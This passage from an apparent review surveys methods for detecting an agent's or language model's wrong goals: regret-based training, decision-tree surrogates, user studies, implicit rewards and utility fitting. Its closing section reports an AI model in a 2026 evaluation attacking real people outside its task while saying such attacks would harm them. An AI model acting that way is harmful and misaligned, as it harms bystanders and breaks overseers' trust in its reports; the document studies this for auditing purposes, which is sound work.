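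The first theorem concerns ordinary training, in which the objective is to maximise average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may stop with this policy. If a share β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average loss exceeds $\beta C$. For example, with α at 0.01 and ε at 0.02, training could stop with a policy whose average loss after deployment exceeds 0.45 when β is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.5.

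Their alternative is to train against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent does badly. The adversary maximises *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected return on a level θ and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The adversary can keep giving a proxy-seeking agent distinguishing levels, so the agent's losses don't get lost in an average. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, that the adversary can reach the relevant levels, and that the reward is correct even in rare ones.

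In three grid worlds, ordinary training generally behaved as the first theorem suggests. When a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, it learned to go to the corner unless about 10 percent or more of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a version of Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner task when 1 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest of them, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, was robust at every positive rate tested, down to 0.001 percent.

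The method did much worse in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. It then did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to get by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the method underestimated what the agent was missing.

These experiments involved training, but rare distinguishing levels cause the same problem when someone tests a surrogate. Like the few test states in which the green door didn't lead to the dock, these levels barely affect overall action agreement, so a surrogate can score highly while completely hiding the fault.

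An adversary could also help here by searching for states where the surrogate and the agent disagree most. Unlike a search for high regret, this wouldn't require a reliable reward, but it would find only faults that the surrogate had failed to copy. If the surrogate had also learned to seek the proxy, it would agree with the agent everywhere, and people would have to find the fault by reading the surrogate.

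### Modified Atari games

The test with the invisible opponent comes from *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations and focused on ones that should make a game easier. Failure on an easier version suggests that the agent had relied on something irrelevant, whereas failure on a harder version may be due to the difficulty.

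In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a road, and one variation stops all the cars. People who had practised the original games did better on 13 of 15 variations and worse on two. The deep agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents based on readable trees lost less than 30 percent on 9 of them, though they also failed on many changes to the gameplay.

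A drop in score is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the results of the CoinRun experiments. It shows that a change affected the agent, but an agent that freezes in front of stationary cars may have no alternative goal. To establish that an agent has a wrong goal, researchers have to show what it competently does instead of the intended task.

The latest work, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), makes such tests much easier to run. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that users can change the rules directly, for example by moving ladders or turning bonuses into penalties. Agents trained on 15 of the original games performed worse on most modifications, including simplifications. The researchers warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, in which case a lower score wouldn't show that the agent had misunderstood the original game. *JAXtari* also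 provides the positions of objects in a readable form, which would make it convenient for comparing surrogates.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared several fidelity measures on agents deliberately given a wrong goal. The closest studies either compare such measures on other agents or use such agents without comparing the measures.

*xSRL* (2024) scores explanations separately on the agent's actions, on which of its policies is in control, and on two Q-values, one for the task and one for risk. The scores come from about 2,000 steps of interaction with several agents, none of which had a known wrong goal. For one agent patched with a safety policy, the explanations had the lowest error on the risk values of any patched agent, at 33.2 percent, but scored only 59.2 percent on identifying which policy was in control. This is a further reason to report the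 measures separately.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has more suitable agents. It trains three policies with different rewards for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and predicts the policy's actions in unseen states. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. This measures only predicted actions, so it can't show whether copying values or rankings would reveal the preferences better. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also uses agents with different known goals, but it scores explanations by whether people can identify the goal.

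A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run in CoinRun. Researchers could train some agents with the coin always at the end of the level and others with it in random places, then fit trees of the same size to each actor's choices, each actor's probabilities and each critic's values. Every tree's features would include the positions of the coin and the wall. The researchers would score every tree by all three kinds of match on ordinary levels, levels with a moved coin and levels with a permeable wall. People who didn't know how each agent was trained would then read the trees and say whether the agent was pursuing the coin, the wall or neither. The comparison must include the agents trained with randomly placed coins, because without them a surrogate that makes every agent look misaligned would get a perfect score.

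## Studies of what people learn from surrogates

Even a surrogate that matches its agent perfectly is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking them to predict an agent's actions, name its goal or say whether they would trust it. People can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Readers who imitate and readers who infer a goal

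Someone who has watched the delivery robot a dozen times could predict what it will do somewhere new by recalling the most similar situation and assuming it will do the same again. Or they could infer its goal and work out how it would pursue it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared these two approaches using policy summaries, which are small sets of states shown with the agent's action in each.

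They first simulated both readers. The imitator copies actions from similar states, while the goal-inferrer uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that fits the examples and then plans with it. To build the imitator's summary, an algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most reduces errors on the remaining states. For the goal-inferrer's summary, it picks short runs that rule out as many alternative rewards as possible.

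The researchers then showed 147 people one summary each and asked them to predict nine more actions. Some people saw a simulation of HIV treatment, with six blood measurements, two drugs and disguised names for everything. Others saw an agent moving on a grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the tile's colour. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time for HIV and 20 percent for the grid.

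| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitator | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Goal-inferrer | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitator | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Goal-inferrer | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78 percent of people described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring a goal, so it makes sense that the imitator's summary worked better. On the grid, where the choice of summary made no significant difference, 27 percent described inferring a goal, 15 percent described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify.

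A summary for a goal-inferrer can leave out whole regions, because the reader can work out by planning what the agent would do there. An imitator given the same summary would have nothing similar to copy in those regions. A summary for an imitator covers many kinds of state but may never show the agent choosing between two things it might want. For example, a goal-inferrer would learn a great deal about the delivery robot from one run in a building where the green door doesn't lead to the dock, but an imitator would learn only what the robot does in places that look like that building.

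The table probably exaggerates how much a mismatch usually lowers accuracy, because the researchers chose summaries and questions on which the simulated readers differed. Across all the HIV states outside the summary, the imitator still got 76 percent right when given the summary meant for the goal-inferrer.

On the grid, people who described inferring a goal got 66 percent of their predictions right, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation. The groups had only 20 and 11 people, and the first group may have done better because they were paying more attention. Some people inferred the wrong goal, thinking the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to tile colours.

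Lage and colleagues' results suggest what different readers need from a surrogate, although the study didn't test surrogates. A tree that matches the agent's actions already does the imitator's job, because it predicts an action in every state. Someone checking whether the agent has the wrong goal has to infer that goal, so the tree must cover states where different goals call for different actions. The reader also has to know where each action leads, which hardly anyone could have known in the HIV task. Q-values help because they already take the consequences of each action into account, but calculating a reward from them still requires knowing where the actions lead.

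### An accurate explanation of a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation with high agreement could persuade people to trust a bad model. The model was a classifier rather than an agent, and it predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 people.

The researchers asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most often wanted. They wrote it as a set of if-then rules so that they could also show people the model itself.

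They fitted three explanations to the model. Like the model, each explanation was a set of rules, and they controlled which features it could include. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each participant saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Said they would trust it |
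|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. The instructions given to every student included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

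The misleading explanations could agree so closely with the model because other features carried much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. The model outputs yes when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs yes when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every case, but if $x_2$ is a feature the model shouldn't use, the explanation doesn't reveal that the model uses it. The delivery robot's training building has the same problem, with the dock as $x_1$ and the green door as $x_2$.

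The students couldn't have discovered the bias from the rules they saw, but it was discoverable by anyone able to query the model. One of the model's rules labelled African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. Changing only the recorded race of such a man and querying the model again would show whether its answer depended on race. A reader could also examine the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree. With 98.2 percent agreement on a test set of about 8,000 defendants, there are roughly 140 such cases, and if they mostly involve people of one race or gender, that is a reason to investigate.

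In a follow-up, six other students could ask for explanations of how the model treated people of different races or genders. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The students also already suspected which features might cause trouble, whereas someone studying the robot would have to think of asking about green doors.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested queries on agents instead of classifiers. Thirteen people tried to work out what triggered a certain behaviour in an agent. Eight could query the agent's behaviour, and five watched fixed video highlights. Six of the eight who made queries adjusted their confidence for good reasons, such as seeing something that contradicted their guess. People who watched the highlights also lost confidence, but they did so because the videos didn't help them check their guesses.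 The groups' accuracy is hard to compare because four of the five highlights viewers had guessed the trigger correctly from two initial videos, compared with two of the eight who could make queries.

### Following a tree's rules

In their user study for SILVER, Qian and Zhao tested a real surrogate, a decision tree distilled from a PPO agent. They showed the tree and some states from Ms. Pac-Man to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao recorded their accuracy and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

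Accuracy here means agreement with the tree, not with the agent. If someone follows the tree correctly 90 percent of the time and the tree matches the agent 80 percent of the time, both happen in about 72 percent of cases, assuming the errors are independent. The researchers chose this tree partly because it outperformed the agent, a questionable reason if the tree is supposed to explain the agent.

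The task didn't require understanding what the agent was trying to do, so even excellent results would not show that people could spot a wrong goal. Like the Ms. Pac-Man tree in *ReShap*, this tree tests unnamed features, so anyone who can compare numbers can find the right action without knowing whether the agent is chasing ghosts or avoiding them. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the main text gives no figures for accuracy, response time or trust.

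### Picking out an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* measured that ability directly. The researchers trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and guessing would score 25 percent.

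| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar state | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the image areas that most influenced the action | 22.5% |

A single action reveals little about a goal, so it isn't surprising that people did poorly with the last two explanations. Expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People identified that goal 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. They identified the other three goals about 30 percent of the time on average.

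Of the four agents, the one trying to lose a life is the most like an agent with misaligned preferences. Even with the video, people identified its goal only 45 percent of the time, and many thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. With the maps, their most common answer was that its goal was to eat dots. The task would be even harder in practice, because nobody would give people a list of four goals that included the right one.

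The study suggests that showing what an agent does over time is more useful than showing its next action. It doesn't show that copying behaviour is better than copying values, because the explanations differed in format as well as content, and none was a surrogate. Each also described the agent's behaviour around one state, whereas a tree can cover the whole game.

People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. More confident answers were more likely to be right with the video, but less likely with the descriptions of the next action. Researchers who reported only satisfaction or confidence could therefore recommend an explanation that leaves people no better at identifying goals.

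Two other studies have useful designs for separating these effects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and measured how well they recognised the causes of an agent's failures separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) had 20 people choose a language model's objective from four options. Half of the 400 judgements followed examples picked by the explanation method and half followed random examples. Random examples are a tougher comparison than guessing, because people can learn something from almost any sample of behaviour.

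### Finding flaws in a reward

Other researchers explain the reward function instead of the policy. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they know where its understanding of their goals is incomplete. It proposes several ways to test how well people understand a reward function, and an experiment to compare explanations.

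Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, generated pairs of partly different runs and showed the reward for each. For example, if a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader might guess that the reward penalises swerving. Wehner tested the explanations on a statistical model standing in for a person, and the model learned a lot about the reward but not everything. People may well learn less, since in the HIV task they did much worse than simulated readers with the summaries meant for them.

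Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used rankings to help people choose between reward functions. Someone who knows the task ranks several options, each a possible run or a gamble between runs, and a version of Kendall's τ measures how closely the reward function's ranking matches theirs. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked disagrees about one of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a τ of two thirds.

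In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to this score made them 41 percent more successful at choosing reward functions that produced good policies. They also reported less mental effort, and 82 percent preferred having the score, but their better choices are stronger evidence that it helped.

The score checks the designers' reward, so it wouldn't have caught the fault in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. To use the score on an agent, researchers would need the agent's own ranking of outcomes, inferred from its choices or from value estimates known to guide those choices.

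*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies how people correct a flaw once it has been found. In the study, a robot that carries a mug has learned too little about one of its objectives, such as staying away from people. The researchers told participants all the objectives and gave them an explanation that always named the one that needed work, then measured how well a reward learned from the participants' new demonstrations matched the intended reward. This tests whether people can act on a correct diagnosis, but not whether they could have made it themselves.

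## Evidence from language models

Unlike an agent that plays CoinRun, a language model can answer questions about its preferences. Developers also train many language models on people's preferences between answers, so there is often a known reward to compare with what an observer infers.

We can apply the earlier terms to a language model by treating the prompt as the state, the answer as the action, and the probability of each possible answer as the policy. A decision tree small enough to read is unlikely to predict whole paragraphs of text, so researchers use a different surrogate, a function that scores answers or events by how strongly the model seems to favour them. They usually call this function an inferred reward if it scores answers and a utility function if it scores events.

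### The reward implied by a model's probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without departing too far from a *reference model*, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training adjusts the language model's probabilities π to maximise the average of

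$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. The best policy has the same softmax form as an entropy-regularised agent's, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

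$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If training reached the best policy, anyone who has both models' probabilities can calculate how much more reward one answer earns than the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. DPO then adjusts the language model until its implicit rewards make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

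Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Probability after tuning | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 0.041 |
| B | 8% | 6% | −0.029 |

The implicit reward ranks answer A first, as people do, but the tuned model is still twice as likely to give B as A. A surrogate that copied the implicit reward would correctly describe what the tuning encouraged but wrongly predict which answer the model gives more often.

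The implicit reward also leaves out anything the model favoured before tuning. If the reference model flatters the user 90 percent of the time and tuning doesn't change this, flattering and honest answers both have an implicit reward of zero, even though the tuned model still usually flatters.

### Tokens as actions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended this result from whole answers to single *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The state $s$ is now the prompt and everything written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. For the best policy,

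$$\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are optimal values that take the penalty into account. The log-probability of a token is therefore its advantage, up to the scale β. Comparing it with the reference model's log-probability gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token.

The right-hand side is the reward with potential-based shaping, using the state value as the potential and no discounting. The token rewards therefore still rank complete answers to the same prompt correctly. But a token's implicit reward may be high because the token itself was rewarded, or only because it made a good ending more likely.

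Rafailov and colleagues tested token rewards on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had tuned to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards picked out both errors, while the other tokens kept similar values. Few surrogates can identify the exact words that a model disfavours, but this hand-picked example doesn't show how often the method works.

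They also tested searching for answers with a higher total log-probability, which in theory amounts to searching for a higher reward. Keeping five candidate continuations at a time instead of one improved the summaries' win rate by 10 to 15 percent, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell. The learned preferences were therefore a useful guide to quality only when the search kept few candidates.

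Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. This presumably includes a model that writes gibberish, so the result can't count as evidence that a model has sensible preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point, that any behaviour fits some combination of reward and planner.

An answer can have a negative implicit reward even if tuning favored it over its alternatives. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the implicit reward equals −β times the KL divergence between the two models. This average therefore starts at zero and has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the reference. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers, so even those answers tend to become less probable during DPO.

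### Ranking accuracy in tuned models

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuned models rank answers as people do. To measure this agreement, they defined *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. With two answers per prompt, guessing would score 50 percent.

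Most of the tuned models scored below 60 percent on common human preference datasets. On one dataset, four models from the Zephyr, Tulu, Gemma and Llama families scored only 40 to 42 percent. Preferred answers are usually longer, and each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. After an adjustment for length, the same models scored 53 or 54 percent.

Perfect training would have done far better. If a share α of people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the best policy satisfies

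$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With α at 60 percent and β at 0.1, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Perfect training would therefore rank the preferred answer first unless the reference model gave the other answer more than about 58 times the probability. After the adjustment for length, the typical attainable accuracy for the four models was between 73 and 98 percent.

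Chen, Malladi and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to the reference model. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is $c$ higher than the preferred answer's, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the reference model typically makes the rejected answer's tokens 1.65 times as probable as the preferred answer's. Then $c$ is about 50, and with β at 0.1 the loss has to fall below 0.007. Training can therefore reduce the average loss considerably without correcting the ranking of any such pair.

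This is roughly what happened when the researchers trained their own models. By the time a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its lowest loss on new data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked training pairs. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

A model with low ranking accuracy may still write good answers, because it may never write either of the answers in a pair. Developers more often report the *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's own answer to another one. Early in training, when the Pythia model was still close to its reference model, its win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate fell. Similarly, a surrogate's agreement with the agent on recorded states can rise while the return from its own actions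 falls.

The tested models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. But the mathematics applies to a DPO model of any size, as does the difference between ranking answers by probability and ranking them by implicit reward. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider the probability ranking more important in practice because a model generates its answers according to its probabilities. That ranking is the right choice for predicting what a model will generate, but the implicit reward is better for finding out what the tuning encouraged.

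Later work also gives reasons to be careful with the implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) mathematically compares every token of one answer with every token of another, calculating a quantity that is generally larger when the tokens are identical. This suggests that what a model learns from one answer affects its implicit reward for another partly through shared wording, in which case two answers with the same meaning could get quite different implicit rewards.

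There may also be no single human ranking to match. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are two types of user, no method can reliably learn from anonymous pairwise choices alone which answers have the highest average reward. For example, suppose 70 percent of users prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 30 percent prefer B by 5. B is better on average, but under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 51.4 percent of comparisons. The choices would look the same if everyone preferred A by 0.055. Pooling the choices of a language model that answers as different characters in different contexts could cause a similar problem.

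### Recovering a reward the researchers already knew

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could recover a known reward from a language model's answers. They used RLHF to make two small Pythia models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They paired non-toxic answers from the trained models with toxic answers from before the training. They then fitted a surrogate, a weighted sum of a language model's hidden-layer activations, to score the non-toxic answer in each pair higher.

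The reward inferred for the 70-million-parameter model correctly classified 84 percent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic, and the one for the 410-million-parameter model correctly classified 89 percent. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the true reward. In Zhou's terms, the inferred rewards gained accuracy but lost some fidelity.

In a simpler experiment with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", the researchers also compared the orderings given by the inferred and true rewards, and found a Kendall's τ of 0.40. This may understate the match, because the true reward had few distinct values and so produced many ties.

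Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. The table gives the share of prompts that led to toxic text.

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is fairly good evidence that the inferred reward captured what mattered in training. The result for the larger model is weak evidence either way, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

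Many different rewards fitted about equally well. The researchers saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that performed well on the smaller model. Some heavily penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since developers can pick the version that suits their needs. But it is a problem for anyone trying to learn what a particular model prefers, because at most one version can be right about how strongly the model avoids toxic text.

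The experiment didn't test whether the method can reveal an unwanted preference, because the researchers knew they were looking for toxicity and chose the pairs accordingly. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward inferred for the smaller model did no better than guessing. That result is a useful warning that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the model had learned to prefer.

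### A range of possible rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, addressed the problem of several rewards fitting equally well. They fitted a probability distribution over possible sets of reward weights instead of a single set, again using pairs of answers from a model before and after RLHF. They processed the pairs in five batches, starting each new batch from the previous batch's result. A wide distribution means that many rewards still fit.

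The inferred rewards were scored on how often they correctly identified which answer in a pair came from the trained model. They were right 75 percent of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained to avoid toxicity, 77 percent for one with 8 billion, and about 73 percent for models trained to be helpful. These figures show that the inferred rewards capture much of what RLHF changed, but a surrogate can distinguish two models' answers without being able to predict what either will write.

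When Bou and colleagues trained the smaller model on the reward inferred from the first batch, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", a fault this score had not detected. Training on rewards from the later batches produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. In a separate comparison, however, a single-round fit identified the trained model's answer slightly more often than the five-round fit did (76.0 versus 75.2 percent of the time).

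The distribution narrowed with each batch, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that they were resolving the ambiguity. But it can also narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. And exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in five batches, so any real gain must come from having more data rather than from splitting it into batches.

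Their method was also good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, then used the uncertainty about each answer's reward to pick out the affected answers. In random pairs of one affected and one unaffected answer, the affected one had the more uncertain reward 86 to 88 percent of the time. The figure for a toxicity classifier was only 55 to 58 percent. The uncertainty also correlated at 0.989 with an answer's distance from the training data, though a linear reward almost guarantees this because its uncertainty grows as the features move away from their average.

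An observer can use these warnings to see where not to trust the surrogate. They don't reveal an unwanted preference, because the researchers put the keywords in the prompts rather than training the language model to favour them. A stronger test would train a model to have a secret preference and ask people who don't know about it to find it from the inferred reward. They would also need features they could read, not numbers from a hidden layer.

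Both studies trained their models with a penalty for departing from the reference model, so the implicit reward offers a separate check on the inferred reward. Anyone with access to the trained and reference models' probabilities could calculate the implicit reward for the same answers and see whether it ranks them as the inferred reward does.

### Utility functions from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a utility function to the choices of each of 23 language models, without starting from a known reward. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

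Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=F\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

The researchers scored the fitted utilities by how many unseen choices they predicted, and the score rose steadily as models got larger. The larger models' preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models, so the sizes of the differences between utilities seem to be meaningful, as well as their order.

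Of the three attempts to infer a model's preferences, only the one by Mazeika and colleagues appeared to expose unwanted ones. They varied the number of lives at stake in different countries and calculated *exchange rates* between those lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny that it favours one country's people over another's.

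The calculation can exaggerate a small bias, however. It assumes that the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$ is

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Suppose saving ten times as many lives raises a model's utility by only 0.2, and mentioning Japan in an outcome also raises it by 0.2. The exchange rate is then ten to one. A model with the same preference for Japan but five times the sensitivity to the number of lives would have an exchange rate of only about 1.6 to one. GPT-4o's figure could therefore reflect a strong national preference, or a weak one combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives. The two slopes $a_X$ would help to distinguish these explanations.

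Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. This shows that developers can change what such questions measure. Unlike the retraining tests in the toxicity studies, this experiment doesn't check whether the original utility function faithfully described the model.

### Does the wording create the preference?

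A model's choice may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that framing can affect both people's and models' choices, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent, which is better than attributing a false preference to it.

Averaging can hide a large effect of order, though. Suppose a model picks $x$ 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 35 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 65 percent, so the utility function indicates a mild preference for $x$, even though the model strongly favours $x$ in one order and favours $y$ in the other. A fidelity score based on the averaged choices would be high, but scoring each order separately would show the mismatch.

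The other reply is that choices driven by incidental wording shouldn't be so coherent. If the choices were mostly noise, a single utility function wouldn't predict unseen ones well, and preference cycles would be common. Larger models also chose more consistently when the researchers varied how they presented the same comparison.

This is a good answer to the claim that the choices are random, but it is less convincing against an effect that is the same in every question. The questions describe the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model might judge each one as news about what has already happened, while someone reading the results would assume that it was choosing what to bring about. Its answers could be coherent under either reading. To test whether the wording matters, researchers could fit a second utility function to questions that ask the model to choose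 an action, and calculate Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking questions with free-form answers, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is well above chance for a choice among many paintings, but the utility function still got a large minority of choices wrong. The test also relied on the models' answers to questions rather than their actions.

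### Answers, actions and suspected tests

A language model working as an agent can do things that conflict with its answers to questions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

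A utility function fitted to direct questions could easily show that such a model strongly prefers not to harm people. The function might predict the model's answers to all further questions and still fail to predict the attack. The attack could come from an unwanted preference or a mistaken belief, since the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The same difficulty arises with the robot that may have mistaken a vase for a shadow, except that here the model's own explanation is unreliable.

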